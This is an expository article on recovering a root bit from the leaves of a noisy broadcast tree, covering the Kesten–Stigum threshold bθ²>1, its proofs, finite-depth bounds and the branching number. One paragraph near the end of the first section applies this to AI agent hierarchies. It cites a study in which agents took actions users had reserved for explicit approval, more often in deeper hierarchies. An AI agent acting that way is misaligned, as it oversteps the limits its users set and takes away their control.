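# Recovering a message from the leaves of a noisy tree: the Kesten–Stigum threshold and hierarchies of AI agents

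## The broadcast problem and the ideas it needs

Broadcasting on a tree is a model from probability theory of how well a message survives repeated noisy copying. A single bit starts at the root of a tree. Each node passes its bit to its children, with some chance of flipping it each time, and an observer who sees only the bottom level tries to work out what the root held. The reconstruction problem is to determine whether the observer's guess can stay better than a coin toss however deep the tree grows. The answer depends on how many children each node has and how noisy the copying is. For the simplest kind of noise, the answer changes abruptly at a single point, the Kesten–Stigum threshold.

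### The model

*Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000) sets out the standard version of the problem. The root's bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so a flip is multiplication by −1. In a regular tree, every node has b children, where b is the branching factor. Each child receives its parent's bit with probability 1 − ε and the opposite bit with probability ε, the flip probability. Flips on different edges are independent. The bⁿ leaves are n edges from the root. The observer knows ε and the tree, including which leaves are siblings, but sees only the leaves' bits.

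The edge correlation θ = 1 − 2ε is usually easier to work with than the flip probability ε. It is the correlation between a parent's bit and its child's, and it equals 1 for perfect copying and 0 for pure noise. A flip probability of 0.1 gives θ = 0.8.

The observer's advantage, Δ, is the probability that the best possible guess is right minus the probability that it is wrong. Guessing by coin toss gives Δ = 0, and a guess that is certain to be right gives Δ = 1. Accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2, so an advantage of 0.5 means being right three times in four.

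Recovery is possible if Δ stays above some fixed positive number at every depth. *Broadcasting on trees near criticality* (Gu, Roozbehani and Polyanskiy, 2020) states the same condition as an error probability whose limit is below one half. By this definition, an advantage that stays at 0.01 counts as recovery, though it may be useless in practice, while an advantage that is 0.6 at depth 5 but then falls to zero does not. At any finite depth, the leaves carry some information about the root if ε is below one half. So someone with a five-level tree needs an estimate of Δ at that depth, as well as knowing whether recovery is possible.

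### One path against many leaves

The path from the root to a leaf has n edges. Each edge multiplies the bit by an independent random sign, which is +1 with probability 1 − ε and −1 with probability ε, so the sign averages (1 − ε) − ε = θ. The leaf's bit is the root's bit times all n signs, so the correlation between the two bits is θⁿ, and they agree with probability (1 + θⁿ)/2.

With any noise, the probability that a leaf agrees with the root approaches 50% as the depth grows. With ε = 0.1, a leaf ten edges down agrees with the root 55% of the time, and one twenty edges down 50.6% of the time. Better copying only delays the loss. With ε = 0.01, agreement falls to about 57% after a hundred edges. A tree with b = 1 is a single chain, so it never allows recovery unless the copying is perfect.

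In a real tree, duplication could preserve information about the root, and Mossel's *Survey* makes this the starting point of the subject. Any one node far down is nearly independent of the root, but all the copies at that level together might still hold a good deal of information about it. With b = 3, a tree has 59,049 leaves at depth 10 and about 3.5 billion at depth 20. The signal in each leaf shrinks like θⁿ while the number of leaves grows like bⁿ. Nearly everything else in the subject concerns which of these two effects is stronger, and they balance at bθ² = 1, the Kesten–Stigum threshold.

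### Two small trees by hand

Let b = 3 and ε = 0.1. At depth 1 the observer sees the root's three children, each matching the root with probability 0.9, independently. The best guess is the majority, which is right if all three match or exactly two do:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

That is an advantage of 0.944, against 0.8 for a single child.

At depth 2 there are nine leaves in three families of siblings. Each leaf matches the root if neither or both of the two edges above it flip, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The leaves are not independent evidence about the root, because siblings share the edge from the root to their parent. If they were independent, a majority vote of the nine would be right 98.8% of the time.

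This cannot be correct, because everything in the nine leaves came through the three children, and an observer who sees those children directly is right only 97.2% of the time. The mistake is treating the leaves as independent. When the edge from the root to a child flips, all three leaves below that child inherit the wrong bit. The table gives the probability of each outcome within one family.

| Leaves in the family that match the root | In the actual tree | If the leaves were independent |
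|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.551 |
| 2 | 0.221 | 0.363 |
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.080 |
| 0 | 0.074 | 0.006 |

A family in which every leaf is wrong is almost thirteen times as likely as it would be if the leaves' errors were independent. It is also more likely than a family with one leaf right, because a single early flip can make every leaf wrong, while leaving one right requires a more specific combination of flips.

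The majority within a family matches the root with probability 0.656 + 0.221, or about 0.878. The three families share no edges, so their majorities are independent once the root's bit is fixed, and the majority of the three is right with probability 0.878³ + 3 × 0.878² × 0.122 ≈ 0.959. No other rule does better on this tree, because this two-stage vote always picks the same answer as belief propagation, which calculates the root's probability exactly from the leaves. *Accuracy-Memory Tradeoffs and Phase Transitions in Belief Propagation* (Jain, Koehler and colleagues, 2019) gives the form of that calculation used here. The second level therefore lowers accuracy from 97.2% to 95.9%, whereas the naive count gave a rise to 98.8%.

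*Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello, 2026) gives the general formula for this dependence. Once the root's bit is fixed, two leaves whose last common ancestor lies k edges below the root have covariance θ²⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾ − θ²ⁿ. In the depth-2 example, the covariance is 0.23 for siblings and zero for leaves in different families. It increases with k because the paths from the root to the two leaves share more edges, and therefore more errors.

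In the binary tree, if exactly one of the root's two edges flips, the two halves of the tree carry opposite signals of equal strength, and a count of the leaves is no better than a coin toss. As a result, the count is wrong with probability at least ε at every depth. Adding more leaves below the flipped edge does not help, because the same flip affects them all.

### Three tools from information theory

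The argument that ruled out 98.8% is an instance of the data processing inequality. If a first quantity influences a third only through a second, the third cannot reveal more about the first than the second does. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove this for a whole family of information measures. In a broadcast tree, each level depends on the root only through the level above, so Δ can never rise with depth. It must therefore settle at a limit, as Jain and colleagues note, and recovery means that this limit is above zero. Mézard and Montanari, in *Reconstruction on trees and spin glass transition*, use the same fact for trees that carry more than two messages. The inequality also applies to a count, a vote or any other summary of the leaves, which can lose information about the root but cannot add any.

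Total variation distance measures how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares the distributions of leaf patterns when the root is +1 and when it is −1. It is half the sum, over all patterns, of the absolute difference between a pattern's two probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no pattern can occur under both. Evans and colleagues show that this distance equals Δ. In the depth-1 tree, only the number of +1s among the leaves matters. The probabilities of three, two, one and no +1s are 0.729, 0.243, 0.027 and 0.001 if the root is +1, and the same numbers in reverse order if it is −1. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.944, which matches the advantage found above.

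Mutual information measures how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A fair root bit starts with one bit of uncertainty. Seeing a child through an edge with ε = 0.1 removes 0.53 of it, and seeing a single grandchild removes 0.32. Mutual information is harder to interpret than an error rate, but proofs often use it because it makes the combined contribution of many branches easier to bound.

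Both measures give the same answer about whether recovery is possible. Mutual information in natural units (one bit is about 0.69 of them) lies between Δ²/2 and Δ, so if either quantity vanishes with depth, the other does too. These bounds come from a chain of inequalities by Evans and colleagues, after correcting one that Gu and colleagues point out is off by a factor of 2.

### Copying or redrawing

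An equivalent description of this process makes many of the results easier to see. Each edge copies the bit perfectly with probability θ and otherwise replaces it with a fresh fair bit. A fresh bit differs from the parent half the time, so the chance of a reversal is (1 − θ)/2, which equals ε. With ε = 0.1, an edge copies the bit 80% of the time and redraws it 20% of the time, so it reverses the bit 10% of the time. Evans and colleagues use this construction to explain why θ, and not ε, is the natural quantity.

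The redraws cut the tree into clusters. All nodes in a cluster have the same bit, and different clusters have independent bits. The correlation between any two nodes is therefore the probability that they are in the same cluster, which happens when every edge on the path between them copied. This probability is θⁿ for the root and a leaf, θ² for two siblings, and θ²ⁿ for two leaves whose paths meet only at the root.

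The picture also separates two difficulties that the flipping description combines. The first is that there may be no leaf with an unbroken line of copies back to the root. On average, (bθ)ⁿ leaves have such a line, which is 5.76 of the nine in the depth-2 example and about 6,340 of the 59,049 at depth 10. If bθ is at most 1, these lines die out as the tree deepens. Lee (2026) explains in *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* that every leaf then lies beyond at least one fresh redraw and carries no information about the root.

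The other difficulty is that the observer cannot tell which leaves are faithful copies of the root. With only two possible messages, a redrawn leaf looks the same as a copied one. The redrawn leaves also do not cancel out neatly, because a redraw just below the root gives a single random bit to a whole branch, and many leaves under that branch then agree with one another for reasons unrelated to the root. So in the two-message case, having some faithful copies among the leaves is not enough for recovery.

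### Where the problem came up

Researchers in several fields worked on this problem separately, at first without realising that they shared it. The first result came from the theory of branching processes, which describes populations whose members reproduce at random. In 1966 Kesten and Stigum published limit theorems for populations with several types of member, and these imply that recovery is possible when the noise is low enough. Physicists met the question through the Ising model of magnetism, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. On a tree, this model is equivalent to broadcasting, with temperature in the role of noise. Evans and colleagues recount that Spitzer claimed in 1975 that, in effect, recovery fails on regular trees at any temperature. Kamae published a counterexample in 1977, and a year later Moore and Snell noticed that the 1966 theorems already covered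 it. Bleher, Ruiz and Zagrebnov settled the question for regular trees in 1995. In computer science, von Neumann had asked how to compute reliably with gates that sometimes fail, and later work on the limits of such circuits produced closely related bounds. Biologists study the most literal version of the problem, in which a trait passes from ancestor to descendants with occasional mutations and they try to infer the ancestor's trait from the species alive today.

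Delegation among AI agents has a similar structure. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a research system, a main agent writes each subagent a brief, which is all the context the subagent gets, and the subagent sends back a condensed report. Losses in such hand-offs (transfers of instructions or results between two agents) are easy to find. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks in which the user had reserved certain actions for explicit approval. Agents took a reserved action in 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervisors and in 19.8% with three, though the deeper systems also had more agents and more hand-offs, so depth may not be the whole cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple estimate of the loss. If each hand-off preserves the user's intent with probability 1 − ε, the share lost after k hand-offs is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, or about 26%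 for ten hand-offs at ε = 0.03. This estimate covers a single path, so it leaves out both what a branching hierarchy could regain by comparing the work of many agents at the bottom and the mistakes those agents inherit from a shared supervisor.

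## Calculating whether the root can be recovered

In a regular tree, the root can be recovered if bθ², the branching factor times the square of the edge correlation, is greater than 1. The gain from branching then outweighs the mistakes that siblings inherit from a shared ancestor. If bθ² is 1 or less, the observer's advantage falls to zero as the tree deepens, no matter how the observer reads the leaves or how much computing power is available. The only exception is a single chain with perfect copying.

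With three children per node and a flip probability of 0.1, θ is 0.8 and bθ² is 3 × 0.64 = 1.92, so recovery is possible. With three children and ε = 0.25, θ is 0.5 and bθ² is 0.75, so it is impossible. Setting bθ² equal to 1 and solving for ε gives the critical flip probability:

critical ε = (1 − 1/√b)/2

Recovery requires a flip probability strictly below this value.

| Children per node (b) | Critical edge correlation (1/√b) | Critical flip probability |
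|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.211 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.276 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.342 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.450 |

Each extra child helps most when nodes have few children. Going from two to four raises the tolerable flip probability by about ten percentage points, and so does going from ten to a hundred. For a known noise level, the branching factor must be a whole number above 1/θ², so halving the edge correlation θ quadruples this bound. The minimum is two children at ε = 0.1, three at ε = 0.2, seven at ε = 0.3 and 26 at ε = 0.4.

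### Why recovery is possible above the threshold

To prove that recovery is possible, it is enough to find a quantity that an observer can calculate from the leaves and that depends strongly enough on the root. Mossel uses the sum S of the leaves' bits, which is the number of +1s minus the number of −1s. The proof compares how far the root shifts the average of S away from zero with how large S usually is.

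If the root is +1, each leaf's bit averages θⁿ, because that is its correlation with the root. There are bⁿ leaves, so S averages (bθ)ⁿ. If the root is −1, S averages −(bθ)ⁿ.

We estimate the usual size of S from its second moment, the average of S². Squaring the sum gives one term for every ordered pair of leaves, equal to the product of their bits. The average of this product is θ raised to the number of edges on the path between the leaves. If their last common ancestor is j levels above them, the path has 2j edges, so the pair contributes θ²ʲ.

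It remains to count the pairs. A leaf's ancestor j levels up has bʲ leaves below it, of which bʲ⁻¹ share a closer ancestor with that leaf. Each leaf therefore has bʲ − bʲ⁻¹ partners at that distance. It also pairs with itself, which contributes 1. Over all bⁿ leaves, the total is:

average of S² = bⁿ × [1 + (b − 1)θ² + (b² − b)θ⁴ + … + (bⁿ − bⁿ⁻¹)θ²ⁿ]

In the nine-leaf tree with b = 3 and ε = 0.1, the nine leaves paired with themselves contribute 9 to the second moment of S. The 18 ordered pairs of siblings contribute 0.64 each, or 11.52 in total. The 54 ordered pairs from different families contribute 0.4096 each, or 22.12 in total. The second moment is therefore 42.64. When the root is +1, the mean of S is 9 × 0.64 = 5.76 and its square is 33.18, so the second moment is about 1.29 times the squared mean.

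For a tree of any depth, with r standing for bθ², this ratio is:

ratio = 1/rⁿ + (1 − 1/b) × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/rⁿ⁻¹)

If r is greater than 1, the terms in the second bracket shrink geometrically, and the ratio converges to (b − 1)θ²/(bθ² − 1). If r equals 1, every term in that bracket is 1, and the ratio grows in proportion to the depth. If r is below 1, the ratio grows exponentially. So the ratio stays bounded exactly when bθ² exceeds 1.

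The table shows the difference for two binary trees of depth 20, each with just over a million leaves. The usual size of S is the square root of its second moment.

| | ε = 0.1 (bθ² = 1.28) | ε = 0.2 (bθ² = 0.72) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of S when the root is +1 | about 12,100 | about 38 |
| Usual size of S | about 18,200 | about 1,550 |

With ε = 0.1, the root's effect on the sum is comparable to the sum's typical size, and adding levels hardly changes the ratio. With ε = 0.2, chance imbalances are forty times as large as the root's effect, and that ratio grows with each added level.

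The terms in the second moment also show where these imbalances come from. Above the threshold, pairs of leaves whose paths separate near the root contribute most, so most of the variation in S comes from a few early flips. Below it, pairs that separate near the bottom contribute most, and the variation comes mostly from the combined effect of many late flips.

### The accuracy this guarantees

A bounded ratio guarantees a minimum advantage. Given a pattern of leaves, let m be the probability that the root was +1 minus the probability that it was −1. The best guess is the sign of m, and |m| is the probability that this guess is right minus the probability that it is wrong. The advantage Δ is therefore the average of |m| over all possible patterns, weighted by their probabilities.

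Multiplying S by the root's bit gives a quantity that averages (bθ)ⁿ, whichever value the root has. Replacing the root's bit with m leaves this average unchanged, because m is the average value of the root's bit given the leaves. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives:

(bθ)²ⁿ ≤ (average of m²) × (average of S²)

So the average of m² is at least 1 divided by the ratio. Since m lies between −1 and 1, |m| is never smaller than m², and Δ is at least as large as the average of m². Letting the depth grow gives the limiting bound:

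Δ ≥ (bθ² − 1) / ((b − 1)θ²)

Evans and colleagues treat the tree as an electrical network to derive a more general form that also covers irregular trees. Gu and colleagues simplify it for regular trees, and their expression is equivalent to the one above.

For b = 3 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.92/1.28, or about 0.719. The observer can be right at least 85.9% of the time at any depth, since Δ never rises as the tree deepens. The true figure may be considerably higher. The Cauchy–Schwarz step loosens the bound, and replacing |m| with m² loosens it more. At depth 1, for example, the same calculation gives an advantage of at least 0.842, and the exact value is 0.944.

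The guaranteed accuracy falls as the noise approaches its critical level. In a binary tree it is 88% at ε = 0.05, 72% at ε = 0.1 and only 53.5% at ε = 0.14, though all three trees pass the bθ² test.

The proof uses only the total of the leaves' bits, so it also covers an observer who has lost track of which leaves are siblings. Gu and colleagues prove the same half of the result without calculating S. They suppose that the observer has only faint evidence about each of a node's children, and they measure this evidence by the average of m². Combining the evidence from the children multiplies this average by about bθ², as long as it remains small. Above the threshold, faint evidence therefore grows on its way up the tree and cannot die out. This means the root can still be recovered when the leaves are read with a fixed amount of extra noise, provided the readings are not pure noise. The extra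 noise lowers accuracy but leaves the threshold at bθ² = 1.

### Why recovery is impossible below the threshold

An impossibility proof has to cover every rule the observer might use, so it cannot rely on the sum alone. Jain and colleagues instead compare two whole distributions: that of the leaves when the root is +1, and that of the leaves when it is −1. Their measure of the difference is a symmetrised form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a pattern has probability p under one distribution and q under the other, the symmetrised divergence is:

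D = sum over all patterns of (p − q) × (log p − log q)

D is zero only when the two distributions are identical. By Pinsker's inequality, the observer's advantage Δ is at most half the square root of D, when D is computed with natural logarithms. So if D tends to zero with depth, Δ does too.

The proof calculates how D changes one level up the tree, first across an edge and then when the children are combined. A given pattern of the leaves below one child of the root has probability p if the child is +1 and q if the child is −1. The child differs from the root with probability ε, so the pattern has probability (1 − ε)p + εq if the root is +1 and εp + (1 − ε)q if the root is −1. These two probabilities have the same average as p and q, but the gap between them shrinks from p − q to θ(p − q).

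To see the effect on D, write s for the average of p and q, and u for (p − q)/(p + q), which is the value of m for the child. The pattern's contribution to D is:

4s × (u² + u⁴/3 + u⁶/5 + …)

Crossing the edge replaces u with θu, which multiplies successive terms by θ², θ⁴, θ⁶, and so on. The largest of these factors is θ², so the contribution shrinks to at most θ² times its previous size. The same holds for every pattern, and therefore for D.

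Combining the children is simpler. Given the root's bit, the leaves below one child are independent of those below another. Their probabilities multiply, the logarithms add, and the divergence for all b children is b times the divergence for one. Putting the steps together for a tree of depth n:

Dₙ ≤ bθ² × Dₙ₋₁

The calculation starts at depth 1, because at depth 0 the observer sees the root itself and D is infinite. If bθ² is below 1, D then shrinks at least geometrically with depth, and the advantage approaches zero. For the binary tree with ε = 0.2, D is 3.33 at depth 1 and at most 0.0065 at depth 20. The advantage at depth 20 is therefore at most 0.04, so an observer who sees all of the roughly one million leaves and uses the best possible rule is right at most 52% of the time.

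Formentin and Külske (2009) gave an earlier and more general version of this argument in *A symmetric entropy bound on the non-reconstruction regime of Markov chains*. They used the same divergence for trees with a random number of children and for other kinds of noise. They also showed that adding up the children's contributions is exact only on average, so for a particular pattern of leaves, the corresponding measure of evidence at a node can differ from their sum. Their condition gives the exact threshold for symmetric binary noise.

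### What happens at the threshold itself

When bθ² equals 1, the inequality for D shows only that D does not increase, not that it vanishes. To prove that it vanishes, we also need the fact that evidence from several children partly overlaps, so once two children strongly indicate +1, a third that agrees adds little.

Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008), in *The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels*, include this overlap in what they call arguably the simplest proof of the symmetric case. Let xₙ be the average of m² in a tree of depth n. They show that:

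xₙ ≤ bθ² × xₙ₋₁ − (b − 1)θ⁴ × (xₙ₋₁)²

The subtracted term accounts for the overlap. When bθ² = 1, the first term on the right is xₙ₋₁, so x falls at every level by an amount proportional to its square and can settle only at zero. Since Δ is at most the square root of x, the advantage also goes to zero.

The advantage vanishes slowly, however. For a binary tree exactly at the threshold and 100 levels deep, this inequality limits the advantage to about 0.2, and the calculation with S shows that it is at least 0.02. The decay is geometric only when bθ² is below 1.

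Above the threshold, the inequality also limits how large x can remain. In an infinitely deep tree, x is at most (bθ² − 1)/((b − 1)θ⁴), which is the lower bound from the previous calculation divided by θ². In a binary tree with ε = 0.14, x is therefore between 0.071 and 0.137, and the best achievable accuracy is between 53.5% and 68.5%. Both accuracy limits fall to 50% as ε rises to its critical value, so accuracy does not jump at the threshold, even though recovery changes from possible to impossible there.

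### Why the edge correlation appears squared

An edge weakens evidence in two ways, and each contributes one factor of θ. One is that a possible flip on the edge makes the evidence less conclusive. Suppose the leaves below a child make it 75% likely that the child is +1, so that m for the child is 0.5. If θ = 0.8 on the edge between the child and the root, the same leaves give m = 0.4 for the root, or a 70% chance that it is +1.

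The evidence is also less likely to favor the root's true bit, because the leaves below the child reflect the child's bit, which may differ from the root's. If the root is +1, the child's m averages only θ times what it would if the child were certain to be +1. Borgs and colleagues combine these two effects to show that an edge multiplies the average of m² by exactly θ².

The same square appears in a polling problem. If b independent witnesses each give an answer that has correlation θ with the truth, correct answers outnumber wrong ones by bθ on average, and chance variation in that margin is about √b. The average margin exceeds the chance variation when b is greater than 1/θ², the same threshold that the branching factor must exceed for recovery.

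Another reason for squaring θ is that its sign doesn't matter to an observer who knows ε. If every edge reverses the bit 90% of the time, θ is −0.8. The observer can invert the bits on alternate levels, which makes the tree equivalent to one with ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.8. Both trees have θ² = 0.64.

Gu and colleagues offer a more concrete picture. They replace the uncertain evidence about each child with an all-or-nothing signal that either reveals the child's bit exactly or reveals nothing. This change never leaves the observer with less information about the root. If a child's signal gets through with probability x, they show that its information about the root is no greater than that of a signal that reveals the root exactly with probability θ²x. The chance that at least one of the b signals gets through is:

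1 − (1 − θ²x)ᵇ

This is the formula for the survival of a family line in which each parent has b potential children and each child survives with probability θ². On average, bθ² children survive per parent, and if that number is 1 or less, the line eventually dies out. An unbroken line of copies survives each edge with probability θ. The binary tree with ε = 0.2 has bθ = 1.2 but bθ² = 0.72. On average, about 38 of its million leaves at depth 20 are connected to the root by an unbroken line of copies, yet recovery fails.

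### How the two halves were proved

The two halves of the result came almost thirty years apart. Kesten and Stigum's 1966 limit theorems were about fluctuations in a branching population, not about recovering the root. According to *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022), they identified bθ² = 1 as the point where the behavior of these fluctuations changes. Above it, the leaf counts, suitably rescaled, approach a random limit whose distribution depends on the type of the original ancestor. Below it, the fluctuations approach a normal distribution that is the same whatever the ancestor's type (Mossel and Peres, *Information flow on trees*, 2003).

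That leaves two possibilities open. The arrangement of the leaves might carry information about the root that their totals do not. The totals might also carry information about the root that is no longer visible after rescaling. In Mossel's example, a count is more likely to be even for one value of the root than for the other.

Kamae's counterexample disproved Spitzer's 1975 claim that recovery always fails on regular trees. Kamae divided the sum of the leaves by its typical size and showed that the result approaches a random limit when θ is greater than 1/√b. If distant leaves kept no information, that limit would have to be constant.

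Moore and Snell, who connected the counterexample to the 1966 theorems, also identified what remained unsolved. Recovery was known to be possible for θ above 1/√b and impossible for θ at or below 1/b, but nobody knew what happened in between. For a binary tree, this open range covered flip probabilities from 0.146 to 0.25.

The method that settled the open range came from a different problem. In 1986 Chayes, Chayes, Sethna and Thouless studied a tree whose leaves are set by independent coin tosses, and asked whether those leaves influence the root. They found that the influence disappears at bθ² = 1. Bleher, Ruiz and Zagrebnov adapted the analysis to broadcasting in 1995 and proved that recovery fails throughout the open range, including at θ = 1/√b. Ioffe soon found a shorter proof.

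Most of the answer was already available in Evans's 1994 doctoral thesis on computing with unreliable components. The thesis contained an inequality that rules out recovery everywhere below the threshold, but not at the threshold itself. Evans and colleagues write that the connection went unnoticed at the time. In 1995 they completed a first version of their own theorem, which extends the result to irregular trees, and they published it in 2000. Ioffe attended a lecture on the theorem and found a different proof of the part about when recovery is impossible.

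These repairs settled the case of two messages with symmetric noise. With more messages, or with noise that favours one bit over the other, recovery is still possible whenever the threshold condition holds, and sometimes when it fails.

### When every leaf is fixed at +1

Suppose someone sets every leaf to +1 instead of generating the leaves by an ordinary broadcast. An observer who applies the usual calculation to these leaves will conclude that the root was probably +1. The weaker condition bθ > 1 determines whether the probability the observer assigns to +1 stays above 1/2 by a fixed margin, however deep the tree is.

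In a binary tree, the belief propagation formula given by Jain and colleagues reduces to a short recursion. If m is the observer's value for each of a node's two children, the value for the node is:

2θm / (1 + θ²m²)

The calculation starts with m = 1 at the leaves. When m is small, each level multiplies it by about 2θ, or bθ for a general tree. So m shrinks to zero if bθ is at most 1 and settles at a positive value if bθ is greater than 1. With ε = 0.2, bθ is 1.2 and m settles at 0.745, so the observer gives the root an 87% chance of having been +1, however deep the tree is.

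This does not conflict with the 52% limit on accuracy at depth 20, because the leaves of a real broadcast are almost never all +1. With ε = 0.2, all 32 leaves of a five-level binary tree are +1 about once in a million broadcasts, and the pattern becomes far rarer with each further level. Mossel explains that for the all-plus question, it is enough that at every depth some pattern of leaves would reveal something about the root, whereas recovery requires such patterns to occur with a probability that does not shrink to zero as the tree gets deeper.

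The two conditions differ by a factor of θ because evidence from different branches combines differently in the two cases. When every leaf is +1, the evidence from all the branches points the same way, so their effects add directly and each edge multiplies the effect by θ. In a real broadcast, the branches partly disagree and much of their evidence cancels. The same happens when coin tosses set the leaves, which is why Chayes and colleagues found the threshold at bθ² in that case too.

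Anyone who tests bθ instead of bθ² will accept trees that lose their message, because the two conditions set very different limits on the flip probability. In a binary tree, recovery ends at a flip probability of 0.146, but all-plus leaves influence the root up to 0.25. With ten children per node, the limits are 0.342 and 0.45.

In the physics of magnets, the two conditions correspond to two temperatures. Formentin and Külske note that having both transitions is peculiar to trees and certain other networks that expand rapidly. As a magnet on a binary tree cools, fixing all the distant atoms in one direction begins to affect the centre at a temperature of 1.82, in units of the strength of the interaction between neighbours. An ordinary arrangement of the distant atoms begins to reveal the state of the centre only at 1.13.

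Preston determined the all-plus threshold for regular trees in 1974, and Lyons extended it to general trees in 1989. *The Critical Ising Model on Trees, Concave Recursions and Nonlinear Capacity* (Pemantle and Peres, 2010) settled what happens at the critical values on irregular trees. Its criteria show that two trees with the same critical noise level can behave differently at that level, depending on how quickly the number of nodes grows. On a regular tree, all-plus leaves have no lasting influence on the root at bθ = 1, and the leaves of an ordinary broadcast keep no lasting trace of the root at bθ² = 1.

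## Estimating accuracy at a given depth and on uneven trees

The condition bθ² > 1 applies only in the limit of infinite depth, and a tree below the threshold can still carry much of its message over a few levels.

### Bounds for a tree of known depth

Evans and colleagues bound the mutual information between the root and the leaves from both sides. Their formula covers any tree in which all nodes on the same level have the same number of children. Let Nₖ be the number of nodes k edges below the root, and let I be the mutual information in natural units (dividing by 0.693 gives bits). For a tree of depth n:

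I ≥ 1 / (2 + 2(1 − θ²) × [1/(N₁θ²) + 1/(N₂θ⁴) + … + 1/(Nₙθ²ⁿ)])

I ≤ the smallest value of Nₖθ²ᵏ among the levels k = 0 to n

The lower bound comes from the sum of the leaves' bits, as in the proof that recovery is possible above the threshold. For the upper bound, Evans and colleagues compare the tree with another in which each node on level k has its own path from the root, sharing no edges with the others. An observer of the separate paths can reproduce the statistics of the original tree by adding noise, so the separate paths carry at least as much information about the root. Together they carry at most the sum of what each carries alone, and one path of k edges carries at most θ²ᵏ. Any level k gives a valid bound, because the leaves depend on the root only through that level.

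For a binary tree with ε = 0.2, θ² = 0.36 and bθ² = 0.72. At depth 2, the sum in square brackets is 1/0.72 + 1/0.72² = 3.32. The lower bound is 1/(2 + 1.28 × 3.32) = 0.160 nats, or 0.23 bits, and the upper bound is 0.72² = 0.518 nats, or 0.75 bits.

| Depth | Lower bound (bits) | Actual information (bits) | Upper bound (bits) | Best accuracy | Accuracy from one leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.231 | 0.263 | 0.748 | 73.8% | 68.0% |
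| 3 | 0.149 | 0.165 | 0.538 | 69.2% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 0.012 | about 0.012 | 0.054 | about 55% | 50.3% |

This tree is well below the threshold, yet an observer three levels down is right 69% of the time. A very deep binary tree with ε = 0.14 is above the threshold, but an observer at its leaves is right at most 68.5% of the time. For a shallow tree, the noise level and the depth matter more than which side of the threshold it is on.

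The exact figures for depths 2 and 3 come from belief propagation. At depth 1, the two leaves agree 68% of the time, giving evidence of strength |m| = 0.882, and otherwise they cancel. The next edge up multiplies this strength by θ, leaving 0.529. At depth 2 the root has two such pairs below it. If both pairs give evidence, the second adds nothing to the accuracy, because the guess stays the same when the pairs agree and the observer can only guess at random when they disagree. The advantage is therefore 0.529 times the probability that the leaves agree in at least one pair, which is 1 − 0.32² = 0.898. The result is 0.475, or an accuracy of 73.8%.

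The number of possible values of m grows too fast to continue this by hand. Garnier-Brun and colleagues instead keep a large pool of sampled values. To go up one level, they replace each value with a combination of two random members of the pool across two randomly flipped edges. After n rounds, the pool approximates the distribution of m at depth n, and the average of |m| is the advantage.

There is also a quick estimate for regular trees. Subtracting 1 from the ratio in the previous section gives v, the variance of the sum of the leaves for a fixed root bit divided by its squared mean. With r = bθ² as before:

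v = (1 − θ²) × (1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/rⁿ)

If the sum were normally distributed, the accuracy of global majority, which counts all the leaves at once, would be the probability that a standard normal variable is below 1/√v. For the tree in the table, this gives 75.4%, 69.5% and 55.2% at depths 2, 3 and 10. The table's depth-10 entry uses this estimate. Evans and colleagues also give an upper bound on Δ, which limits the accuracy at depth 10 to 59.6%.

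The estimate is very inaccurate when the noise is low. For a deep binary tree with ε = 0.01, it predicts an error rate below one in a million. The true error rate of global majority is at least 1%, because on a binary tree that rate never falls below ε. Garnier-Brun and colleagues show that the normal approximation underestimates the error exponentially as ε falls, and that it becomes accurate near the threshold.

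### The branching number

On an irregular tree, the branching number replaces b. Evans and colleagues prove that recovery is possible if the branching number times θ² is greater than 1, and impossible if it is less than 1.

The branching number can be defined through percolation, which keeps each edge of an infinite tree with probability p and deletes the rest. For small p only finite pieces remain, and for large p an infinite piece survives. The branching number is 1 divided by the value of p that separates these two cases. In a regular tree, a node keeps on average bp of its b children, so the threshold is p = 1/b and the branching number is b.

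The branching number can be defined equivalently using cutsets, which are sets of nodes that every infinite path from the root must cross. For a given number g, each node k edges below the root has weight g⁻ᵏ, and a cutset's total is the sum of its nodes' weights. If g is above the branching number, some cutsets have totals arbitrarily close to zero, and if g is below it, all totals stay above a fixed positive number. When g = 1/θ², the weights are θ²ᵏ, and a cutset's total is an upper bound on the information that gets past it.

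The number of nodes per level can be a poor guide to the branching number. Suppose a tree has one infinite trunk, and the trunk node k edges from the root also carries a complete binary tree that stops after k levels. Level 40 then has about two million nodes. All of them are on or below the trunk node at distance 20, because the side trees that start higher up have ended. With ε = 0.05, the correlation across each edge is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so that trunk node's correlation with the root is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and no observer of level 40 is right more than 56% of the time. Any single trunk node is a cutset, and for any g above 1 its weight shrinks to zero as the node is chosen farther from the root. The branching number is therefore 1, and recovery fails at any noise level.

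Averaging the number of children can also mislead. If levels alternate between one child per node and four, the average is 2.5, but the population only quadruples every two levels, so the branching number is 2. At ε = 0.17, θ² is 0.436. Multiplying it by the average gives 1.09, which is above the threshold of 1, but multiplying it by the branching number gives 0.87, so recovery is impossible. The average is correct when each node draws its number of children independently from the same distribution and the tree survives.

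### Resistance and weighted votes

The branching number settles only the infinite-depth question. For a finite irregular tree, Evans and colleagues' electrical-network bound guarantees a minimum accuracy. An edge whose lower end is k edges from the root has resistance:

(1 − θ²)/θ²ᵏ

Resistances in series add, and for branches in parallel the reciprocals add. If R is the total resistance between the root and the leaves, then:

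Δ ≥ 1/(1 + R)

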